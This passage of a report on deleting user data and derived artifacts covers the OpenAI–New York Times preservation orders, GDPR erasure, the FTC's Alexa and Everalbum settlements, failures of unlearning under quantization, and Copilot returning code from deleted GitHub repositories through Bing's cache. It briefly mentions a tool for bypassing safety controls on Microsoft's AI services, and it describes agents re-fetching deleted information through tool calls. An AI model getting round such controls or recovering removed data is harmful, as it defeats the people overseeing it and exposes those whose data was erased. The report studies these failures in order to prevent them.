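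*New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) advises companies to build systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. It also concludes that courts won't accept a conflict with privacy law as a sufficient excuse for destroying possible evidence. That is a fair reading of Wang's orders, but one magistrate judge's rulings in a single case are limited evidence of what other courts will do.

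### How the duty ended

The parties negotiated an end to the hold, and Wang approved it on 9 October 2025. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats as of 26 September. It still required OpenAI to keep what it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

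Under a narrower hold, OpenAI agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts associated with nearly 90 web domains listed by the publishers, most of them apparently small news sites. The European exception does not apply to these accounts, so their logs are kept wherever the requests came from. The parties also left OpenAI's general duty to preserve evidence unchanged, so the agreement did not settle whether its earlier deletions had been lawful.

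In an update of 22 October, OpenAI described the remaining data as "limited historical April–September 2025 user data". The data probably begins in April because chats deleted in the second half of that month were still within their 30-day deletion window when the order was issued on 13 May. The agreement sets no date for deleting the data, so a user outside Europe who deleted a chat between April and September can't know when it will disappear.

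### The sample of 20 million chats

Preserving the chats did not give the publishers access to them, so they originally asked for 120 million logs from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost and proposed 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample left out temporary chats, deleted chats and Enterprise logs. It therefore contained none of the kinds of consumer chat that the May order was meant to save.

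OpenAI de-identified the sample by removing details, such as names, that point to a person. It then resisted handing over the whole sample and proposed to search it and produce only the relevant conversations. Wang ordered full production in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that one reason was that OpenAI had not explained why users' privacy was still at risk when a protective order already covered the case.

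In *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI told its users that the newspaper wanted "20 million of your private ChatGPT conversations". In its formal objection of 24 November, OpenAI (2025) cited an article by the law professor Paul Ohm on the failure of anonymisation. This concern has some force, because a chat that mentions a small town, an employer and a rare illness can identify someone without naming them.

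Stein upheld Wang's decision on 5 January 2026. Wang had rejected OpenAI's argument for searching the sample first, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes Stein's finding that her rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law" and that she had adequately balanced users' privacy against relevance. Under the "clearly erroneous" test, a judge asks whether the first decision was defensible, so Stein's ruling is weaker support for Wang's approach than a fresh decision would have been.

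By then the publishers had the sample but could barely use it. OpenAI had delivered it on 15 December after an AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 per chat. The News Plaintiffs quote Wang telling OpenAI at a January hearing that the data was "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

On 9 March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. They appear to be the two sets of chats, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, that the News Plaintiffs describe in their brief. OpenAI's staff had compiled and de-identified them for internal tests, and the larger set existed by June 2023.

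These sets are derived artifacts, and they still existed years after the tests. OpenAI told the court that they contained nothing beyond the logs it had drawn the 20 million chats from. That answered the publishers' claim that the sets were new evidence, but the second copy is a problem for users. If OpenAI did not also remove a chat from the test set when its user deleted it, a de-identified copy survived even without a court order.

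### The dispute over sanctions

On 9 July 2026 the News Plaintiffs asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They allege that after the Times sued, OpenAI destroyed billions of consumer chats and nearly all its API logs, and at least 24 times compressed other logs so that nobody could search them. They also allege that it deleted chats in breach of the May 2025 order and misled the court about its ability to search its records.

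OpenAI denies this. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026) quotes a spokesperson calling the allegations "blatantly false" and accusing the Times of trying to invade the privacy of people unconnected with the case. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed its opposition on 14 August, arguing that it had not violated the preservation order or misrepresented its search capabilities.

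The publishers' brief is one side's argument, and heavy redactions make parts of it impossible to check. The publishers also give inconsistent figures for the number of chats OpenAI replaced in the sample. They say it replaced just over a million because it had deleted the originals and another 731,402 because of a processing error, or roughly 1.7 million in all, but elsewhere they put the total at over two million. The allegation about the order is still serious. Wang remarked in February 2026 that there was "an ongoing issue about how and whether" OpenAI had complied.

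The dates of the deletions will matter. The publishers say the deletions happened while the order was in force, but a chat that a user deleted after 26 September 2025 would instead raise the question of OpenAI's general duty to preserve evidence. Under Rule 37(e) of the federal rules, a court can order measures to cure the harm when a party loses electronic evidence it should have kept. If the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the court can also tell the jury to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to that party.

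The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats and to find that the full logs would have shown substantial copying. A provider in OpenAI's position therefore risks losing part of its defence if it keeps a deletion promise that a court later decides it should have suspended. This gives providers a strong reason to preserve too much, because users are unlikely to find out that their chats stayed on a server for an extra year.

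The sanctions request appears undecided. By mid-September the parties had moved on to the central question of whether training on news articles is fair use. CNA's *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense* describes a less redacted version of the publishers' filing on that question, released on 17 September.

### How Article 17(3) would treat the hold

In its answers to users, OpenAI raised the question of whether the order violated the GDPR but said only that it had to follow the law. Wang did not analyse the privacy laws that her order overrode, and the October agreement removed most of the European data before anyone needed a ruling. This analysis therefore relies on the wording of the GDPR.

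Suppose a user in Dublin deleted a chat in June 2025 and asked OpenAI to erase it. The exception for legal obligations probably would not let OpenAI keep the chat, because the order came from an American court, but the exception for legal claims might. That exception does not specify whose claims it covers, so it could apply to evidence the newspapers need as well as evidence OpenAI needs for its defence.

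The difficulty is showing that the hold was necessary. The best argument for it is that nobody can test whether deleted chats differ from the rest once they are gone, and OpenAI locked the copies away in the meantime. But estimating a rate doesn't require every chat. If one deleted chat in 1,000 reproduced an article, a random sample of a million deleted chats would normally give an estimate within about 6 per cent of the true rate. Wang invited proposals for limiting the hold or testing whether the deleted chats differed. Article 17(3) could probably justify keeping a sample, or keeping everything for the few weeks it takes to draw one, but it is a weak basis for keeping every European user's deleted chats for more than four months.

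The narrower hold on accounts linked to listed domains fits the exception better because it connects particular accounts to particular claims. OpenAI would still need to show why it needs all the logs from each account.

Handing chats to the publishers raises a separate issue under Article 48 of the GDPR, which restricts the enforcement of foreign judgments that require a controller to transfer or disclose personal data. The judgment must be based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, unless the controller has another ground for transfer under the GDPR. The article doesn't mention preservation, so it is more relevant to the 20 million chats than to the hold. It would apply to any European chats among the 20 million only if the de-identified text could still be linked to a person.

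## Regulators on transcripts, face embeddings and incomplete erasure

Unlike the newspapers, which accuse OpenAI of deleting too much, regulators more often pursue companies for failing to delete enough. Two American cases concerned material that companies had derived from users' data. Amazon allegedly kept transcripts of voice recordings after parents had asked it to delete the recordings. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had to delete embeddings of users' faces and software it had built with their photos. Both cases predate today's AI agents, but transcripts and embeddings are derived artifacts regardless of what software makes them.

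The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, investigated both companies. The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 17 of the GDPR, so the FTC relies on a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under that ban, a company that promises deletion and doesn't carry it out can break the law even if no statute required the deletion.

### Alexa's transcripts

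Amazon saves requests to Alexa, its voice assistant, as both audio and text. By default, it kept both indefinitely. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles, and Amazon told their parents they could delete a child's recordings at any time.

The Justice Department's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), filed after a referral from the FTC, alleges that until mid-2019, when parents selected "delete recording", Amazon deleted only the audio. It kept the transcripts in "residual data stores", where it could still use them to improve its products. The play button and the written text both disappeared from the screen, so parents had good reason to believe that Amazon had deleted both.

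The allegations about location data show how hard such a fault can be to fix. The Alexa app collected the location of users' phones, and Amazon told users they could delete this information. According to the complaint, Amazon discovered in February 2018 that deletion requests did not remove some copies in secondary storage. It recorded the fault as corrected in October 2018, found in April 2019 that it was not, and took corrective action in September 2019. It then found more deletion errors on five occasions, the last in early 2022. If this account is accurate, Amazon took about four years to fix deletion in its own systems, even with far more engineers than most employers have.

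The claim about children rests on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). The FTC's rule implementing the act lets parents have their child's personal information deleted and lets companies keep it only as long as reasonably necessary. The rule defines personal information to include an audio file of a child's voice, as well as information about the child that a company collects online and combines with an identifier, such as a customer number. Amazon used identifiers to link the transcripts to the children's profiles, so the government considered the transcripts personal information in their own right. The government also argued that Amazon's promise to delete "voice recordings" implicitly covered the transcripts. A similar argument could apply to a chat service that promises to delete a conversation but keeps a summary of it.

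Amazon settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court decided whether they were true. Amazon said publicly that it keeps recordings until parents delete them so that parents can see how their children use Alexa and Amazon can improve its services. It also said that parents can easily delete both recordings and transcripts. This is consistent with the complaint, which alleges that Amazon stopped keeping the transcripts in mid-2019, four years before the settlement.

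### What Amazon had to delete

Amazon's settlement took effect on 19 July 2023, when the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington entered the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023). The Justice Department announced the terms in *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*.

The order defines "Voice Information" as audio collected through Alexa and "any related full-text transcripts". Amazon must delete both when a user asks. The definition excludes records that nobody could reasonably link to other personal information, and messages the user sent to someone else. For children, the duty covers all personal information Alexa collected from them.

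Amazon had six months to set up a process for finding children's profiles unused for 18 months. It must then delete the personal information in each one within 90 days, unless a parent asks to keep it or the child starts using the profile again. Amazon also had 90 days to publish why it keeps location and voice data and how users can request deletion. The deletion provision sets no deadline for acting on an individual request, whereas the GDPR gives a controller a month to report what it has done.

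The order is more lenient towards Amazon on derived artifacts. It defines a "Data Product" as any model, derived data or other tool developed from the covered information, including data that software infers about a person. After deleting someone's information, Amazon may not use it to create or improve a Data Product. But this restriction expressly exempts the use of Data Products that Amazon created before the deletion.

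For example, suppose an adult asks Alexa several questions about asthma in March, Amazon's software infers that the user has asthma, and the user deletes the recordings in April. Amazon must delete the audio and the transcripts. The duty to delete voice information does not cover the inference, because it is not a full-text transcript, and Amazon can keep using it because it is a Data Product made in March, before the deletion. A child's parents may have a better argument for deletion, because information about a child that is linked to an identifier also counts as personal information. But that category covers only what Amazon collects from the child, and a court might not treat Amazon's own inference as something it collected.

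Samuel Levine, who then headed the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that companies may not keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms". The order stops future training on deleted data but leaves in place the algorithms Amazon had already trained.

### Everalbum's face embeddings and models

Everalbum's app, Ever, stored users' photos and videos and had a feature that grouped photos by the people in them. The software recognised faces by computing an embedding from each one.

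The FTC (2021) alleged that Everalbum had told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned the feature on. But the app turned it on automatically, and only users in the European Union or one of three American states could switch it off. The FTC explained in a post for businesses that Everalbum also extracted millions of face images from users' photos and combined them with public datasets to develop its own face recognition technology. It sold some of that technology to other companies under the name Paravision. It also allegedly promised to delete the photos and videos of users who deactivated their accounts, but kept them indefinitely.

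These too are allegations, which Everalbum neither admitted nor denied. When the FTC (2021) announced the case, it noted that such a complaint means it has "reason to believe" a company has broken the law.

The terms are in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which the agency made final in May 2021. They reach three kinds of material:

- Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts.
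- It had 90 days to delete every face embedding made from the data of a user who had not expressly consented to it.
- It had the same 90 days to delete any "Affected Work Product", meaning models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever users.

The order let Everalbum keep the photos of people with active accounts, but the company had to delete their face embeddings unless they had consented to them. It also had to delete any model developed using Ever users' biometric information, even if those users had consented. The order's definition of biometric information includes an ordinary photo of an identifiable person's face. Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

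An exception for legal holds let Everalbum keep material when a court order or the rules on preserving evidence required it, but the company had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why. Once the duty to keep the material ended, Everalbum had 30 days to confirm deletion. A similar deadline would have helped ChatGPT's users in 2025, since OpenAI's agreement with the newspapers sets no date for deleting the chats OpenAI still holds.

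The deletion provision doesn't mention copies of the technology that Paravision's customers already had. Everalbum paid nothing under the settlement, and Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty* treats the loss of the algorithms as the real penalty. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the requirement to delete them an "important course correction". According to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, he contrasted it with earlier settlements in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion, but both kept what they had built from the data. A company that keeps what it built from misused data may still profit after paying a large fine.

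| | Alexa (2023) | Everalbum (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | Recordings and location data, when the user asks | Photos and videos from deactivated accounts, within 30 days |
| Direct copies | Full-text transcripts, when the user asks | Face embeddings made without express consent, within 90 days |
| Models | Amazon may keep using models built before the deletion | All models built even partly with users' biometric information, within 90 days |
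| Payment | $25 million | None |

The settlements probably treat models differently because the allegations differed. Everalbum had allegedly misled users to get the data it trained on, whereas Amazon's main fault was keeping data it had collected openly. On that reasoning, an employer whose agent properly read and summarised a file before it expired looks more like Amazon. But neither settlement is binding precedent, and relying on Amazon's terms as permission to keep summaries would be risky.

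In January 2025, the FTC finalized an order requiring Gravy Analytics, a company that sold location data, to delete its historic location data and the products it developed from that data. The order has exceptions, including one for data that Gravy de-identifies.

### The European check on erasure

The EDPB report on the right to erasure, adopted on 10 February 2026, covers ordinary practice at hundreds of organisations. Nine of the 32 participating authorities used the questionnaire in formal investigations, and the other 23 used it to gather facts. Some also asked for documents on the organisations' internal procedures.

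The authorities contacted 7,943 controllers, and 764 responded, mostly public bodies. Four of the authorities that contacted the most controllers had response rates between 0.6 and 14 per cent, while the others that were gathering facts had rates of at least 60 per cent. The EDPB suggests that some controllers didn't respond because they had no procedure for erasure requests or feared an investigation. If so, the weakest controllers are underrepresented, and the overall rating of "average" may be too high. Most respondents had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, so many of the procedures they described had not been used in that time.

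Besides retention periods, back-ups and anonymisation, the authorities found four recurring failures:

- Seventeen authorities found controllers with no procedure for handling requests, or an incomplete or rarely reviewed one.
- Staff training was missing or too general, so employees could fail to recognise a request.
- Thirteen authorities found that controllers gave people too little information about the right or how to use it.
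- More than a dozen found controllers misapplying the exceptions, in some cases without examining the individual request.

Several controllers could not identify all the data that a request covered because they had never mapped where they stored it. One believed that personal data in emails was outside the right to erasure by default. Others treated deleting a profile or an app as erasure, while the account and other data stayed in their internal systems. The EDPB recommends mapping storage locations and checking that erasure has taken place. An employer following this advice would need to include its agents' memory stores and caches in the map, or it would miss them.

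### Back-ups and anonymisation

Half of the authorities raised concerns about back-ups, which many controllers excluded from erasure by default without giving a reason. Others deleted data in stages over long periods, and one country's authority could not tell whether this happened "without undue delay".

The EDPB accepts that editing back-ups may be inadvisable, since organisations need them intact to recover from incidents such as ransomware attacks. It therefore does not insist that controllers edit every back-up, but a controller that leaves one alone should keep track of erasure requests and apply them again to any system it restores. Suppose an employer erases a former employee's data on 3 June, then loses a server and restores it on 10 June from a back-up made on 1 June. The restored server contains her data again, and the employer needs the list of requests to erase it a second time.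 If the server also held an agent's memory store, the employer could not find the note about "the warehouse complaint" from a list containing only her name. It would also need a record of which entries it deleted the first time.

Some controllers had better methods, such as overwriting the personal data in back-ups with random characters, which removes the contents but leaves the back-up's structure intact. One used a tool that, at the end of the retention period, collected everything about a person from all its systems, moved it to an anonymised system that employees could not open, and permanently erased it a month later. This depends on whether the tool can find everything. It would work for records with a common customer number, but less well for an agent's paraphrase.

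Many controllers anonymised data instead of deleting it, in some cases to keep statistics. Some used weak techniques, such as masking only part of the data or replacing names with codes. Large organisations did not reliably do better. Some of them used weak masking, while some medium-sized ones had strong methods.

The report mentions several earlier penalties for erasure failures. Finland's authority fined a private parking company €75,000, partly for keeping personal data it no longer needed, and a court reduced the fine to €70,000. The Dutch authority fined a company €6,000 for ignoring removal requests. These fines are small compared with the GDPR maximum of €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They are only examples, but they give controllers little financial reason to search for obscure copies.

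### When a derived artifact is personal data

The American orders list the derived artifacts that a company must delete. The GDPR's right to erasure instead covers personal data, defined as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so it applies to a derived artifact only if the artifact meets that definition.

An agent's summaries of what people wrote or did usually count as personal data. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU Court of Justice held that a candidate's answers were his personal data, and so were the examiner's comments on them. An agent's summary of a complaint resembles those comments because it is someone else's account of what a person wrote or did. The summary doesn't need to name the complainant. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, a person is identifiable if the controller or someone else could single them out by means they are reasonably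 likely to use, taking into account cost, time and technology. If everyone in the department knows who made "the warehouse complaint", a memory entry with that phrase is personal data about the complainant.

Embeddings are harder because the same numbers may identify someone to one organisation but not to another. The Court dealt with a similar problem in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing each name with a code that only the SRB could match to a person. Five people complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, but a lower court annulled its decision.

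The Court of Justice set aside the lower court's judgment. It held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expressed it. It also held that whether coded data are personal data can depend on who holds them. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which held the key, but might not be for a recipient with no reasonable way of identifying the authors. The duty to inform people, however, depended on the SRB's position when it collected the comments, not on whether Deloitte could later identify the authors. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, which use the same definition of personal data as the GDPR.

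Suppose an employer stores embeddings of its grievance files with an outside hosting company. The employer's index connects each embedding to a file and each file to an employee, so for the employer the embeddings are personal data and the right to erasure covers them. The host can't claim to see only numbers if it also stores the original passages, as vector databases often do, and its claim is weaker if it can reconstruct text from the embeddings, which a later section covers. Even after the employer deletes a file and its index entry, the embedding may still be personal data if the employer can recover identifying text from it. Face embeddings are biometric data if software uses them to recognise particular people, and the GDPR protects biometric data more strictly than most personal data.

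In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator, the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident. A controller that considers its model anonymous has to document how it reached that conclusion. Authorities then decide case by case, considering the means that the controller and others are reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

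The opinion also allows for remedies like the one in Everalbum. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority may order it to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If that is impossible, the authority may order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided the measure is proportionate. The opinion guides authorities but does not bind courts, and it predates the *SRB* judgment by almost nine months. The EDPB is writing guidelines on anonymisation that take the judgment into account. Until it publishes them, a controller that treats embeddings or a model as anonymous takes a risk, particularly if it still holds the data needed to identify people.

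### Deleting a model and unlearning

Deleting a model removes everything it learned, including what it learned from data that nobody objected to. Machine unlearning is meant to keep the model and remove only the influence of particular data, usually through further training that adjusts the weights, but it may only suppress the information. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues found that language models unlearned with methods designed to protect their other abilities retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. When the researchers stored the weights as four-bit numbers, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83 per cent. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding often erased the change. These were research models and test datasets, so the percentages may not hold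 for commercial systems. But a developer could pass a test for forgetting, compress the model for release and unknowingly restore much of the information. Retraining from scratch without the data avoids this problem but requires another full training run.

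## Private code repositories that Copilot could still read

Amazon and Everalbum held the leftover copies, so the government could order them to delete them. Often, though, another company has made the copy, and the source's owner may not know it exists. In February 2025 the Israeli security firm Lasso reported that Microsoft's Copilot could return code from GitHub repositories that their owners had deleted or made private. GitHub is a site where programmers store and share software, and a repository holds one project's files. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had saved copies of the repositories' pages while they were public. Copilot was using data from the public web here, not an employer's files.

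### Lasso's search

Lasso's investigation, described in *Wayback Copilot* (2025), began with an August 2024 LinkedIn post claiming that OpenAI was training on private GitHub repositories and exposing their contents. Lasso found that the repository in question had once been public and that Bing still listed its pages. ChatGPT, which uses Bing for web searches, could not read the repository's contents and made up plausible ones based on its name.

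Lasso then found one of its own repositories in Bing. Its staff had briefly made the repository public by mistake. ChatGPT sometimes confirmed that it existed but gave no data from it, whereas Copilot returned its contents.

To find out how common this was, Lasso worked in four steps:

1. It used a public archive of GitHub activity to list repositories that belonged to organisations and were public at any point in 2024.
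2. It tried to open each one. A "404" (page not found) error meant that the owner had deleted the repository or made it private.
3. It searched Bing for the missing repositories and extracted any cached pages.
4. It scanned those pages for access keys and other secrets, and for the names of internal software packages.

This produced cached pages from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations, including Google, IBM, PayPal and Microsoft. The pages contained more than 300 keys, tokens and other secrets. They also named more than 100 internal packages that could be vulnerable to "dependency confusion", in which an attacker publishes a malicious package under the same name so that the company's software installs it.

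Lasso counted repositories in Bing's cache and did not ask Copilot about each one. Its post describes only two retrievals through Copilot, but TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot* reports that more than 20,000 repositories "can still be accessed through Copilot". In a press release, Lasso (2025) also refers to "entire confidential archives", although a single cached page seems to have been enough for a repository to count. Some owners had probably published their code on purpose and later retired it.

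The secrets are a better measure of the harm because one working key can be enough to let an intruder in, even though they came from at most about 1.5 per cent of the repositories. Lasso sells products for monitoring companies' use of AI, so it benefits from alarming figures, and neither TechRadar nor the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist describes repeating the tests. The basic finding is still credible, because Lasso could compare Copilot's answer with its own repository.

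Lasso contacted the affected organisations and advised them to revoke or replace any exposed keys. A revoked key is useless to anyone who finds it in a cache, but an employer has no similar remedy if the cached page describes an employee's grievance.

### From a public page to a stale copy

The failure took several steps, each of them ordinary:

1. **Crawl.** Bing's crawler, a program that visits web pages and downloads them, reads a public repository.
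2. **Cache.** Bing stores a copy of each page and indexes its text for searches.
3. **Change at the source.** The owner deletes the repository or makes it private. GitHub now shows an error to anyone without permission to see it.
4. **Stale copy.** Bing's copy stays as it was until Bing replaces or removes it.
5. **Loss of the public link.** Bing stops letting people open cached pages, but keeps the stored text.
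6. **Answer.** Someone asks Copilot about the repository, and Copilot uses the stored text to answer.

Making a repository private changes who may read it but deletes nothing. Bing copied the page while the repository was public, and when Copilot answers from that copy, nobody checks with GitHub whether the repository is still public. A retention label on the original would not have helped, because GitHub had already stopped showing the page and Copilot was using Bing's copy.

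Lasso could not see inside Microsoft's systems, so it inferred from Copilot's answers that Copilot had used the Bing cache. The code might instead have come from another site or from Copilot's training data. The Bing cache is the more likely explanation for Lasso's own repository, which was public only briefly.

### What Microsoft changed

Lasso notified Microsoft in November 2024. Microsoft classified the problem as low severity, citing its "low impact", and considered the caching acceptable. Within two weeks, according to Lasso, Bing had removed the links to cached pages and closed the web address that served them.

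Lasso presents this as a response to its report, but Microsoft gave a different reason. Search Engine Roundtable's *Official* (2024), published on 12 December, quotes Bing's announcement that it had removed the links that week because the web had become more reliable and many pages were not designed for cached viewing. Bing had been testing the change for months, and Google had already dropped its links, so the removal may have had little to do with private code. Lasso's press release also gives a later date, January 2025, for the restriction on public access. Microsoft may have removed the links first and closed the address later.

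Lasso tested Copilot again on 14 January 2025, after the change, and it still returned code from a repository that had disappeared from GitHub. Microsoft had taken legal action against a group it accused of building tools to bypass the safety controls on its AI services, and the repository contained one such tool. TechRadar, citing an interview that Lasso's co-founder Ophir Dror gave to TechCrunch, reports that the tool could make "offensive and harmful" images with Microsoft's cloud service.

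Calcalist's *Microsoft Copilot flaw exposes thousands of private GitHub repositories* describes the restriction on Bing's cache as "effectively mitigating further exposure". Lasso's January test contradicts this. The restriction may even have made the problem harder to notice, because a repository's owner could no longer open Bing's cached page and see what it contained. Bing's webmaster tools still show what Bing has crawled, but they are meant for people who run websites, not for programmers who keep repositories on GitHub.

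It is unclear whether Microsoft later stopped Copilot from using stale copies. As of July 2026, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1174* (2025) listed partial mitigations but no later fix. This is weak evidence that the fault persists, because the entry relies on two reports from early 2025 and its editors may not have revisited it. Asking Copilot about the same repositories today would not settle the question, because Bing may have discarded the old pages. A better test would be to publish a new repository containing an invented secret, wait for Bing to index it, make it private and then ask Copilot for the secret at regular intervals.

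### Keeping a page out, or getting it removed

Website owners can limit what Copilot uses by adding tags to a page's code. Microsoft's *Announcing new options for webmasters to control usage of their content* introduced two such tags in 2023 for Bing Chat, Copilot's predecessor. NOCACHE let Bing Chat show only a page's address, title and a short extract, and NOARCHIVE kept the page out of its answers. If a page had both tags, Bing applied the weaker NOCACHE rule, so adding both protected the page less than NOARCHIVE alone. Search Engine Journal reports that Bing's newer guidelines apply the two tags to Copilot.

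Tags would have done little to help the repository owners in Lasso's study. GitHub controls the HTML of its repository pages, so owners can't add tags to them. Even on a site the owner controls, the tag must be there when Bing crawls the page, because once the page is private, the crawler gets an error and can't read a tag added later.

The remaining option is to ask for removal. Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* directs people to Bing's Content Removal Tool if information is no longer on a website but still appears in Bing, where they can request removal of the page or an outdated cached copy. This is an obvious way for an organisation that has published personal data to meet its duty under Article 17(2) of the GDPR, but the organisation first has to suspect that Bing has a copy.

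The tool may not always work. In *Bing Webmaster Content Removal Tool not working*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, synchropsy (2025) complained that personal information still appeared in Bing after a website's owner had deleted it. Because the page's address still worked, the tool would accept only a request about an outdated copy, which required a word that was in the cached version but no longer on the page. It then rejected the user's words. This is one person's unverified account, but it suggests that someone may need to know what a hidden copy contains to have it removed.

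### Connectors that copy workplace files

Employers create a similar cache when they connect an assistant to their other software. A *connector* is a program that copies the text of files in a system such as a wiki, customer database or personnel system into the assistant's own index. Staff can then ask one assistant about all of these systems. The index usually includes a copy of each file's permissions too, so that the assistant shows a grievance file only to people who could open the original.

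Both copies can become outdated. If the employer deletes the file, its text may remain in the index. If a manager leaves the personnel department and loses access to the file, the index may still list her as a permitted reader. Lasso's case is closer to the second fault, since many of the repositories still existed but were no longer public.

How long the index stays out of date depends on how the connector learns about changes.

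| Method | What the connector does | When a deleted file leaves the index |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Waits for the source system to report each change | Soon after the report, if it arrives |
| Incremental crawl | Asks for files added or changed since the last crawl | Only if the source system also reports deletions |
| Full crawl | Lists every file and compares the list with the index | After the next full crawl |

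An incremental crawl can miss a deletion because a deleted file no longer appears among the changed files. In the grievance example, the deletion job removed the file on Sunday 1 March 2026. Suppose the employer's connector runs a full crawl every Saturday and an hourly incremental crawl that doesn't detect deletions. The file would stay in the index, and the assistant could use it to answer questions, until the full crawl on 7 March. An employer that knew only about the hourly crawls might reasonably have expected the text to be gone by Sunday afternoon.

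The delay can also exceed the interval between full crawls. If the personnel system is offline on Saturday, the connector can't distinguish an unavailable file from a deleted one. A cautious engineer will have programmed it to keep its entries until the next successful crawl, because otherwise a brief fault could empty the index. An employer that disconnects the personnel system has to check that this also removes the text already copied, because no later crawl will remove it.

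Employers have more control over a connector than GitHub users have over Bing. They can run a full crawl after each deletion job and then use the assistant to search for a distinctive phrase from a deleted file. Before choosing a product, they need to ask how quickly it detects deletions and permission changes, because the advertised interval may apply only to new and edited files. A connector that fetches each file when it is needed and stores nothing avoids the stale index, as a later section explains.

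### Fetching deleted information again

An agent whose developers have removed a fact from its model and memory may still recover it by searching the web, querying a database or following a link from an earlier session. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this the *tool-call channel*. Copilot's retrieval of the deleted image tool through Bing is probably a real example.

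In the grievance case, suppose the employer has deleted the file, the index entry and the agent's memory of the dispute. In April a manager asks the agent to prepare for a meeting with the employee. The agent searches the manager's email, finds a copy of the summary that a colleague forwarded in February, and saves a new note about the complaint. The deletion worked in each place it covered, but the agent's memory again contains the deleted information, now dated April.

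Lin and colleagues argue that blocking particular tool calls is not enough, and that an agent must also unlearn the habit of looking for the information. Under their demanding standard for success, no permitted way of questioning the agent may recover the target facts beyond a set limit, and the agent's performance on everything else may not fall by more than a second set amount. The standard applies only within a declared set of sources that the agent may use. An employer could list the systems its agent can reach, but it could hardly guarantee that no copy of the information exists anywhere on the web.

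For expired records, however, finding and deleting the other copies is more reliable than retraining the agent. The agent in the example was running an ordinary search for a meeting, not trying to recover a deleted grievance, and an agent trained to avoid such searches would be much less useful.

Lin and colleagues built AUBench to test forgetting across a whole agent, using an existing set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They used three unlearning methods on two fairly small language models to remove what the models knew about ten of the authors. They then gave the models a memory store, a search tool for local web pages, or both. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct one, so a lower score on questions about the ten authors suggests better forgetting.

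Memory raised the score on the forgotten authors in five of the six combinations of model and method. In one combination, the score rose from 16.8 to 30.1 with memory alone and to 36.9 with both memory and search. According to the paper, the memory and search stores never held the facts to be forgotten, so the results do not measure how often deleted facts survive in either place. Notes about the other authors may have raised the scores by supplying similar wording.

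The paper is inconsistent on this point. Its account of how the researchers built the search pages implies that the pages cover all 200 authors, and its conclusion suggests that memory can restore answers removed from the model. Until Lin and colleagues clarify what the stores contained, readers can't use the scores to estimate how much deleted information an agent would recover.

The search results would be hard to interpret anyway. Giving the models only the search tool lowered their average score on the forgotten authors from 29.7 to 12.9, but it also halved their score on the authors they were supposed to remember, from 34.9 to 17.3. One of the two models often returned nothing. In the combination that reached 36.9 with both memory and search, the model used the search tool for only one of the 200 questions about forgotten authors, so searching can't explain the increase. AUBench is more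 useful for its definition of the tool-call channel than for its measurements. Lasso's retrievals, though there are only two, are better evidence that an assistant can return what an owner has removed.

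## Deleted embeddings that remain in vector databases

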